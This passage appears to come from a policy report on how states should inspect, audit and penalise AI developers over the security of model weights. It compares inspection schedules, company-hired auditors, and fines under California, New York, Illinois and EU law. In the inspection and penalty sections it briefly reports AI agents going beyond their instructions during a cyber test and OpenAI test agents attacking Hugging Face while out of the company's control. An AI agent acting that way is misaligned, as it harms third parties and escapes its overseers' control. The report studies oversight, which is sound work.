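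The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that attackers are using automated tools that search thoroughly, learn from failure and cost little to run. These tools can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A fault that lasts six months, like Y-12's broken camera, therefore gives attackers ample time to find it.

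In its warning, the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So a developer with strong defences may not need a new full inspection every few months. But the authority needs to know that good practice is still in place, and a test from two years ago is poor evidence of that.

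AISI's figures give a rough idea of how quickly a test goes out of date. AISI estimates the length of the security tasks that AI models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the February pace continued, the tasks would become about 6 times longer in a year and about 200 times longer in three. Nobody knows whether it will, but even at the November pace they would become more than 20 times longer in three years.

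### A schedule

For a company licensed to hold a model far ahead of anything public, a reasonable schedule would look like this.

| Visit | When | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | Every year | All the steps from documents to performance test, then a return visit |
| Short retest | Six months after each full inspection | Repeat attacks that worked before and try new techniques |
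| Visit without notice | At least twice a year at each site, on random dates | Check access lists, logs, cameras and the response to an alarm |
| Triggered visit | Within days of the event | Examine whatever the event has put in doubt |

Testing once a year is a compromise. A simulated attack that follows the European model takes at least 12 weeks, not counting repairs, so a company could hardly go through several a year. The retest can be shorter because the attackers already know the building and the network. For developers that have only registered with the authority, a visit every year or two and an occasional surprise check might be enough.

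Some triggers come from the company, such as a new site, a more capable model or a report that a safeguard has failed. Others come from outside, such as an employee's tip or a credible complaint from another government. The fisheries opinion requires flag states to investigate complaints of that second kind. A sudden improvement in attackers' abilities should also be a trigger. After AISI's result in December, an authority could have ordered every licence holder to test its network against the new models within a month.

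An unannounced visit works only if the inspectors get in quickly. If reception keeps them waiting for two hours, staff have time to remove a forgotten drive or correct an access list. The licence could limit the wait to, say, 30 minutes and treat a longer one as a failed check.

The number of visits is manageable. Six licensed developers with two sites each would need 6 full inspections, 6 retests and 24 surprise visits a year, plus return visits and any triggered ones. Finding people skilled enough to carry them out is harder. AI can help, since a model that can attack a network for $168 can test one for the same price. But an automated attacker can damage live systems or go beyond its instructions, and AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests. Inspectors would have to supervise such agents closely, and preferably run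 them on a copy of the network first.

### Keeping the inspection secret

After a few visits, the authority will have every leading developer's approved plans, network maps and list of weaknesses. A thief would want that collection almost as much as the weights. Governments do lose sensitive files. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records covering 21.5 million people.

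Inspectors can also leak what they learn in other ways. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job applicants, all of which would work on an inspectorate as well as on a company. Inspectors may also pick up research secrets unrelated to their visit. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's framework to the techniques behind AI models and point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these techniques.

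Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. In an inspection, the person who tests the locks would not need a map of the network. Inspectors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's own computers and take away only their conclusions. Nobody from the authority would handle the real weights, since the attack team can use a decoy. The authority would store its findings offline, separately for each company, and undergo break-in tests itself. In October 2026, AISI described changes to the security of its own AI evaluations and acknowledged that work remained.

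Inspectors who examine SL4 or SL5 systems also need security clearances, because they will learn what the state knows about foreign intelligence services. Clearance can take months and excludes many foreign specialists, whom the industry employs in large numbers. The authority would have to recruit and vet people well before the first licence is issued. It shouldn't treat a clearance as a sign of technical skill.

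Inspectors also have to keep the company from learning too much about a test in advance. Federal inspectors returned to Y-12 a month after the break-in to examine the guards. On 29 August 2012, one of them noticed a copy of the next day's written test in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him. Many guards and their supervisors had received the test, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the answers had leaked too. The inspectors had to rewrite the test. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat but doubted the testimony that nobody had intended to, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). In 2004, the Office of Inspector General had found that two Y-12 guards saw computer simulations of a mock attack beforehand,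 and it heard of similar problems going back to the mid-1980s.

An AI authority should keep its plan for a test attack secret from everyone at the company except the few people who can stop the test in an emergency, and it should change the plan for each test.

The best testers to simulate an attack may come from the state's own intelligence agencies, which know how their foreign counterparts work. That creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that discovers a new flaw in widely used software may want to keep it secret for its own operations. The developer would then stay exposed to any other service that found the same flaw. The licensing law could require testers to report every weakness they find to both the authority and the company, even if their agency would prefer otherwise.

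## Can a state rely on auditors that the developers hire?

A government that cannot find enough skilled inspectors may be tempted to let companies hire private auditors instead. The United States took this approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for developers to bring in outside auditors. "Super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general, since that is Trump's preferred name for it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

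### What the Accord asks for

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments in an accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each company should have internal controls that monitor whether its frontier models behave as intended and what they can do, including any help they could give with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

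The Accord set no dates, but on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against.

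The Accord is not legally binding, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The text does mention possible future "laws or regulations", and Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

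The Accord's scope is a bigger problem for the security of model weights. The four commitments that Mascellino describes concern what models do, including whether they break into other systems, and none mentions theft. An auditor could therefore do everything the Accord calls for without checking who can copy the weights.

### Whose vigilance is it?

International law does not require every inspector to be a civil servant. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, for example, lets a flag state entrust ship surveys to private organisations, usually classification societies that the shipowner pays. But the state remains answerable for the result, because the same rule requires it in every case to "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency" of the survey.

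The rulings on due diligence call for monitoring and enforcement but leave the state some choice of method. An audit could therefore count towards a state's vigilance if the law requires the audit, the state learns the auditor's findings, and the state can act on them.

The Accord's audits fail this test. The company hires the auditor, the board committee gets the report, and no official has a right to see it. Even an excellent audit would show only that the company was careful, not that the government was. The Accord is also a set of promises, and the seabed judges held that even a binding contract with a company cannot replace laws and administrative measures.

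The American government could reply that it does more than collect signatures. It has created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. The task force obtained the December deadlines, and Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If officials received such reports, questioned the companies and followed up, they would be doing some monitoring themselves. That would be better evidence of vigilance than the audits, although a task force without legal powers can do little about a company that refuses to cooperate.

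A state that delegates authority to auditors by law may also have to answer for their mistakes. Under Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the acts of a private body count as the state's own when the law empowers that body to exercise governmental authority and it acts in that capacity. If a statute let auditors grant or refuse a licence to hold model weights, an auditor's careless approval would probably be the state's own act. An auditor who only advises a company's board has no such authority.

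### Why delegate at all?

The case for private auditors is strongest where expertise is scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Krywko, who reports this view in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that enough qualified people are hard to find. A private firm can pay more than a government and spread its specialists across clients in several countries.

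Private firms can also start sooner than a new authority, which needs a statute, a budget and security clearances before it can inspect anything. Security auditors already have staff, methods and professional rules. They can also visit more often than most regulators could. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

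Delegation also saves public money. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers' employees for much of its certification work. In March 2019 its acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself. The figures for AI would be far smaller because there are few frontier developers, but the FAA's estimate helps explain why legislators like delegation.

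Private auditors can have access that even a well-funded regulator lacks. A developer can by contract let an auditor into every building where it keeps its weights, including data centres abroad that a state's inspectors may not enter without the other government's consent.

These arguments support using auditors, but they do not show that the company should choose them. Using private firms also does not increase the number of experts. If an authority and three audit firms all recruit from the same few hundred people, the authority may end up with fewer inspectors than if it recruited alone. Krywko also reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Auditors of weight security would at least have established methods to draw on, because testing whether someone can steal a file is an older skill than judging whether a model is safe.

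### What happened when polluters hired their auditors

The best evidence on company-paid auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They also tested extra inspections there in a separate experiment.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required the plants that could pollute the most to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, the scheme accepted only certified auditors and limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same plant. But the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

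The researchers and the regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, with 233 plants, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
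- In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also repeated measurements at plants in that group to find out how honest the old system was. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, which honest mistakes would not explain.

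Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they too reported more truthfully on the plants in the new system, where their incentives were different. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, a modest amount, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

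The results count against relying on professional standards alone. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, rightly objects that the Accord does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review, but she does not propose taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Her remedies would help, but Gujarat already had certification and rotation when its auditors were inventing numbers.

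Auditors of AI developers may do better. A large international firm has a reputation to lose, whereas a small laboratory in Gujarat might have depended on a few local plants. The experiment also tested random assignment, central payment and repeated readings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

The problem is also worse for AI because a misleading audit is harder to expose. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and find a false number, but a security audit involves many judgements about which attacks to try and for how long. An auditor that wants to please a developer can agree to leave out the backup servers, or to stop the simulated attack after three days, and then truthfully report that it found no way to reach the weights.

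### The regulator that delegated to the manufacturer

American aviation shows what can go wrong when a capable regulator delegates too much. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and published its majority staff's findings as *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

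The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to check on its behalf that the aircraft met the safety rules. Boeing selected and paid these representatives, and they reported to its managers. Under an older arrangement, the FAA had appointed such representatives itself and dealt with them directly.

The inquiry found that this system failed at critical points. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring closer scrutiny and more pilot training. They consulted one of the representatives, who agreed. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the test result, although some of the representatives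 knew about it.

In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure from the company, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also criticised FAA managers, who had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's engineers. Better representatives would not be enough if the regulator saw its job mainly as helping the company finish on time.

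A committee of experts appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective, and recommended improving delegation rather than abandoning it. In December 2020, Congress also kept the system, but it required the FAA to approve each representative, banned interference with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

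The Accord's auditors are more independent than Boeing's representatives because they work for a separate firm. But the FAA had legal authority over those representatives and could take back any task it had given them. The American government has neither power over the Accord's auditors.

### Keeping the state in charge

A licensing law could use private auditors and avoid most of these faults. The table compares the Accord with an arrangement in which auditors work for the competent authority.

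| | Under the Accord | Working for the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The authority, from a list of approved firms |
| Who pays? | The company | A public fund, financed by a fee on every licence holder |
| Who decides what to test? | The company and its auditor | The authority, based on the licence conditions |
| Who receives the report? | A committee of the company's board | The authority and the company, in full and on the same day |
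| Who checks the auditor? | Nobody outside the company | The authority's own testers |
| What follows a bad report? | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem | An order with a deadline, a new test and, if necessary, a penalty |

Random assignment of auditors works less well with six developers than with hundreds of factories. Perhaps only three or four firms could carry out a serious simulated attack, and each would expect to be assigned to every developer eventually. A firm might audit a developer leniently in the hope of selling it other services. The law could therefore bar a firm from selling anything else to a developer while it audits that developer and for some years afterwards. It could also limit when individual auditors may go to work for a developer they have audited, though a strict limit would deter some of the few people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

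Close contact between auditors and developers is another risk. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. An auditor who is present every day sees more than one who visits once a year. But Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo warned that auditors find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. An authority could get much of the benefit with less risk of capture by embedding auditors for six months at a time and having different people carry out the performance test.

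Amodei also wanted to let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary passages from the evaluators' published findings, but not findings that were just unfavourable. Chiodo objected that a company that reserves this right has already failed on safety. Some secrecy about the security of model weights is unavoidable, because a public list of weaknesses would help thieves. The better solution is to give the authority the whole report and let it decide what to publish. The company could add comments but not remove anything from the authority's copy.

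Auditors also depend on what employees tell them. Chiodo puts access to people ahead of access to documents, because even a million files can be useless to an auditor. But employees who talk to auditors can put themselves at risk. For example, a company might dismiss a safety researcher for breaking its rules on sensitive information after she tells an outside evaluator about a gap in its defences. She might reply that talking to the evaluator was part of her job.

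A company has good reason to control who shares the details of its security. But if employees do not know what they may tell an evaluator, many will say nothing. A law could allow them to use a secure channel to answer any question from an approved auditor or the authority, and forbid the company to punish them for answering.

To re-check auditors' work, the authority needs its own experts. They could repeat a fifth of each auditor's tests within a few weeks, as in Gujarat, and compare the results. They could also work with one or two senior people at the company to set a trap, such as giving an unapproved account access to a decoy file. If the auditor's report does not mention the account, the authority has evidence that the auditor did not look thoroughly. With these checks in place, private firms could do the frequent, routine work, such as reviewing access logs each quarter. The authority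 would run the annual performance test itself and make every licensing decision.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a similar division for tests of what models can do. Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, wants to combine companies' own evaluations, independent assessments and government tests, with mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would keep authority over the requirements, but the industry would have an early role in putting them into practice, and companies could use that role to make the requirements easier to meet.

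A duty to act on the findings matters most, and governments may resist it. Under the reasoning in the Corfu Channel case, a state's knowledge of a danger is the first step towards holding it responsible. A government that receives a report about badly guarded weights can no longer claim that it didn't know, so it may prefer that the report go to the company's board. A legislature can prevent this by making audits compulsory, as some American states have begun to do, and by requiring the auditor to send every report to the authority. For each serious weakness, the authority would then have to order a repair by a fixed date or explain in writing why it had not. Without such a duty, known faults can go unrepaired for months, as they did at Y-12.

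## What penalties would count as enforcement?

An order to repair a security fault works only if the company expects to lose more by ignoring it than by obeying. In its fisheries opinion, ITLOS held that penalties must be sufficient to deter violations and deprive offenders of what they gained. No court has applied this test to AI developers, but it is the most exact one available. A government can use simple arithmetic to check whether its own laws meet it.

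The tribunal referred to the sanctions "applicable" to illegal fishing. That word suggests that the test concerns what a state's law allows, so the relevant figure is the statutory maximum, even though a judge or regulator may impose less in a particular case.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company can save an amount B by skimping on security, the chance that the authority catches it is p, and the fine is F. If the company skimps, it saves B and loses p × F on average. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average result, will therefore comply only if p × F is at least B, so the fine must be at least B divided by p. The economist Gary Becker gave the classic account of this reasoning in 1968.

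A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion saves $100 million by leaving old backup servers connected and hiring too few security staff. The authority has a one in ten chance of finding out. A fine of $100 million would equal the saving, but the company would pay it only one time in ten, so it would still be $90 million better off on average. The fine has to be $1 billion to deter it. If the authority can also confiscate the saving, a fine of $900 million is enough.

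The formula leaves some things out. A theft also hurts the developer, because a rival may get its best model, so B should be the saving minus that expected loss. Managers may also fear a scandal more than its average cost suggests, and then a smaller fine would be enough. Delay means the fine must be larger. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, it will treat a $1 billion fine that arrives after five years of litigation as a cost of about $620 million.

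### One company under three laws

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its compliance or does not report a serious incident. For a single violation, the hypothetical developer would lose $100,000 on average, a thousandth of the $100 million it saved. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose only $1 million.

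The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. For the hypothetical developer, 3% is $900 million. That is far more than the developer saves, but with a one-in-ten chance of detection the expected fine is $90 million, slightly less than the saving. The fine would deter the company only if the chance of detection were at least one in nine.

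Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the Commission has to consider deterrence. It also has to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, and show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The fine for a first offence will therefore probably be much lower than the maximum. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that two other European laws set higher ceilings, at 4% of turnover for data protection and 6% for online platforms. A maximum fine under either law would deter the hypothetical developer.

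Christoph also gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover, for a company that withholds information or refuses access to its model. Article 101 contains no such reduction, and its 3% ceiling applies to both. This matters because a company with a serious fault to hide would gain from refusing to cooperate if the maximum fine for refusal were a third of the maximum for the fault.

California also has an older and much broader law against unfair business practices, the Unfair Competition Law. Its penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*, allows up to $2,500 for each violation.

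New York and Illinois have followed California's recent law but raised the maximum penalty for repeated violations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same amounts and requires developers to have a framework and an annual audit from 2028.

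| Law | Maximum for one violation | Average cost at a one in ten chance | Violations needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | $100,000 | 334 |
| EU, Article 101 | $900 million | $90 million | One maximum fine falls just short |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | $250 | 400,000 |

Both kinds of ceiling work poorly when the developer is a young company. A developer with a turnover of $200 million might have a model as dangerous as any other, but Article 101 would limit its fine to €15 million. SB 53's penalties wouldn't apply to it, because they cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

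### What counts as one violation?

Under the American laws, the size of the penalty depends largely on how a court counts violations. Suppose the hypothetical developer states in its framework that only 40 people can read the full weights of its best model, and an inspector finds that another 60 could read them for a year. A court might count one violation in total, one for each of the 60 people, one for each day, or one for each person on each day. The table shows the maximum penalty under each method, assuming that New York and Illinois judges would treat every violation after the first as a later violation.

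| Method | Violations | SB 53 | New York or Illinois | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broken promise | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Each person | 60 | $60 million | $178 million | $150,000 |
| Each day | 365 | $365 million | $1.09 billion | $912,500 |
| Each person on each day | 21,900 | $21.9 billion | $65.7 billion | $54.75 million |

If each day counted as a separate violation, the New York and Illinois penalties would be large enough to deter, while California's would remove the gain but not deter. No counting method in the table brings penalties under the Unfair Competition Law up to the $100 million that the company saved. The largest figures are unrealistic because SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation and American courts can strike down excessive fines.

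SB 53 does not explain how to count violations when a lapse continues, and practice under the older law helps only a little. *People ex rel. Flippo v. Silva* (2017) involved two mortgage loans to one borrower. The penalties came to $21,500, apparently because the trial court counted each day until the sales closed as a violation. Another judge might have counted one violation per loan.

The question has become more pressing since November 2026, when California sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law after AI agents that the company was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the complaint seeks $2,500 per proven violation from each of two defendants and refers to about 700 agents and more than 80 incidents. The penalties would total roughly $400,000 if each incident were one violation,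 or $3.5 million if each agent were. The state also wants court orders and the surrender of any profits, which could cost the company much more. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and this may be why California used the older law.

A court could reach a large total under the Unfair Competition Law by counting each misled customer as a separate violation. If the company had misled 400,000 customers about its security, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. The law is therefore better suited to punishing a false public promise than weak security itself.

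A legislature can remove much of the uncertainty by making each day at each site a separate violation, or by capping penalties at a percentage of a large sum. An earlier California bill took the second approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the limits would be $100 million and $300 million.

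Lawmakers have since reduced the penalties. Amendments to California's SB 53 lowered its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York lowered its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Neither change made the laws easier to defend under the fisheries test.

### Why larger fines may still fail

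Higher maximum fines might still not deter anyone, because a theft of model weights may go unnoticed. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights each year. If someone notices 40% of such thefts, and investigators can trace half of those to the developer's neglect, the chance of a fine is only 1% a year. To deter the developer, the fine would then have to be $10 billion, a third of its turnover.

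Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If a thief quietly copied a file from an AI developer, nobody outside the company would know to raise the alarm.

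It is therefore better to penalise a security lapse than the theft it allows. An inspector can find an unregistered account whether or not anyone has misused it. If regular inspections raised the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two, the fine needed to deter lapses would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. The law should also make concealment cost more than disclosure, for example by halving the fine for a fault that the company reports itself. SB 53 is weak here because a developer has to report a theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", which is too late for the authority to warn people.

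The harm can also exceed what the company could pay. If the hypothetical developer is worth $50 billion and poor security creates a one in a thousand chance each year of a disaster costing $500 billion, the average harm is $500 million a year. The company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its average loss is at most $50 million a year, which is less than it saves by skimping on security. It would have a financial reason to take the risk even if a court were certain to hold it liable for all the harm.

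The government may also be reluctant to punish. A fine of $1 billion could slow a company that ministers regard as a national champion, or one whose models the army uses. If the company believes officials would pursue only half the cases they discover, its estimate of the chance of a fine falls from 10% to 5%, and the fine needed to deter it doubles to $2 billion. Officials would be even less willing to impose a fine that large.

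It helps if more than one office can bring a case, because others can then act if one official is reluctant. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53, and the same is true of the main penalties in Illinois. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue too. But this gives companies a greater risk of conflicting demands from prosecutors who know little about security.

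### Orders and suspensions

A correction order avoids some of these problems because it comes after the authority has found the fault. The order should name the fault, set a deadline and require the company to pass a new test. To comply, the company has to spend the money it was saving by not fixing the fault.

A daily penalty can give the developer a reason to obey the order. If skimping saves the hypothetical developer $100 million a year, each day of delay is worth about $274,000. Because the authority already knows about the fault, the penalty needs to be only slightly higher than that. New York and Illinois have a daily penalty, but it applies to a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement or leaves false information in one. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) sets it at $1,000 a day, which is less than half a percent of what the hypothetical developer would save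 each day.

Suspension is much more expensive for the company. A developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day, so a two-week suspension would cost it more than $1 billion in revenue. But it would also cut off customers who did nothing wrong, including hospitals and public agencies, and it would not protect the weights, because a thief can copy a model from a server whether or not the company is selling access to it.

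A suspension should therefore address the specific security fault. The authority could order the company to disconnect one unsafe site, reduce the number of people who can read the weights, or pass a test before training a more capable model. These orders might barely affect customers, but they would give the company a strong reason to fix the fault. The US Commerce Department had few such options in June 2026, when its export restriction led Anthropic to switch off its models for everyone.

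Christoph explains that under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers mainly concern whether a model is on the European market. To prevent theft, an order must also require the company to delete the copies it still holds after sales stop, or move them to encrypted storage with no network connection, though neither step affects copies that have already been stolen.

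SB 53 does not provide for correction orders or suspensions for insecure storage. The state might still get a similar result from a court, since the California Attorney General's table of penalties lists injunctions among the remedies for any unlawful business practice. Getting an injunction is slower than issuing an inspector's order, and a prosecutor first has to build a case.

### Personal liability of officers

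A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while the executive who cut the security budget may already have collected a bonus and left. Lawmakers can change that by letting a court fine individual officers, take back their bonuses or ban them from running another licensed company.

In a different kind of case, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally in June 2026 over ChatGPT's risks to the public. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That sum would matter little to a wealthy executive, but a public trial or a ban from office might matter more.

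Personal liability can also make security worse. Engineers may stop writing down their doubts if a prosecutor could later use them as evidence, and good candidates may refuse to become head of security. The company might blame someone whose request for more money it had refused. A law could reduce these risks by punishing only officers who knowingly lie to an inspector, or who ignore an order when they have the authority and money to carry it out. Few people would then be punished, but they could not pass the penalty on to shareholders.

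### The case for cooperation

Many regulators prefer advice and negotiation to punishment, for good reason. A company that expects help may show the inspector weaknesses nobody else would find, but if it expects a fine for every fault, it will have its lawyers answer the inspector's questions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that requiring transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

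The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the best-known answer to whether regulators should punish or persuade in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that some companies want to obey the law and resent being treated as criminals, so a regulator that always punishes turns them against it. Others comply only when it pays, and a regulator that always persuades lets them break the law unpunished.

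Their solution is a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator begins at the base with advice and persuasion. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspending or revoking the licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, but only because the company knows that the regulator can go as far as revoking its licence.

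Severe powers therefore make gentle supervision more effective. By this reasoning, SB 53's lack of intermediate measures is as much of a problem as its low maximum penalty, because an official whose advice fails can threaten little except a lawsuit over a small sum. The European Union has a fuller range of measures. Its AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues fail, WSGR Data Advisor reports. Under Article 93, the Commission can also make a company's commitments binding, which lets it end a case without a fine and still enforce what the company promised.

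Responsive regulation needs repeated contact, because the regulator has to see how a company reacts before deciding what to do next. That suits an authority that visits six licensed developers several times a year, but it works less well when a frontier model is exposed, since a thief may copy the weights while the regulator is still giving friendly advice. For a fault like that, the authority should immediately order the developer to disconnect the server and decide later whether to impose a fine. For a minor fault, such as a missing signature on an access form, it can start by talking to the developer.

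Friendly contact with developers can also lead to regulatory capture. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information and the power to bring cases themselves. Few such groups could safely receive a list of a developer's security faults, but security-cleared members of a legislative committee could see how the authority had handled each fault.

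### When leniency becomes neglect

In its fisheries opinion, ITLOS requires a state to investigate a well-founded complaint, but to take action afterwards only "if appropriate". The state may therefore decide, once it has investigated, that no penalty is necessary.

Suppose inspectors find 12 unregistered accounts that can copy a developer's weights. The company closes them the same day, explains how they were created and passes a new check a week later. A written warning would be reasonable, particularly if the company had reported the accounts itself. A fine might add little and could discourage future reports.

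Six months later, inspectors find nine more accounts with the same cause. The earlier warning has failed, so the authority needs a stronger measure, such as an order to rebuild the access system with a daily penalty for delay. If a third visit finds the fault again, the authority should consider closing the site or blocking the next training run. An authority that sent the same warning three times would have trouble describing this as a choice of method, because it would have known about the fault, had the power to act, and seen the warning fail twice.

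The reasons for leniency matter too. An authority with few staff may reasonably postpone a minor case to deal with an urgent one. It may also give a company longer to fix a weakness if a temporary measure protects the weights in the meantime. Protecting the company's lead over foreign rivals is a much weaker reason, because it has no bearing on whether a thief can take the model. A foreign government harmed by a theft would argue that the host state had knowingly exposed it to that risk to benefit its own industry.

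How much leniency is reasonable also depends on the danger and changes over time, just as the state's duty of diligence does. Giving a developer six weeks to fix a network weakness might have been acceptable in 2024 for a model little better than those anyone could download. The same deadline is hard to justify in late 2026 for the most capable model in the country, when automated attackers can search a network in hours.

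An authority may never need to fine anyone if companies quickly obey every correction order, so a low number of fines does not by itself show neglect. But even a diligent authority cannot make up for a statute that gives it too little power. It might find the same fault three times, ask for the maximum fine each time and still collect only $3 million from a company that saved $100 million by not fixing it. The legislature would be at fault in that case, and the state is responsible under international law for its legislature's failures as well as its inspectors'.

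## How could a state prove that its supervision is real?

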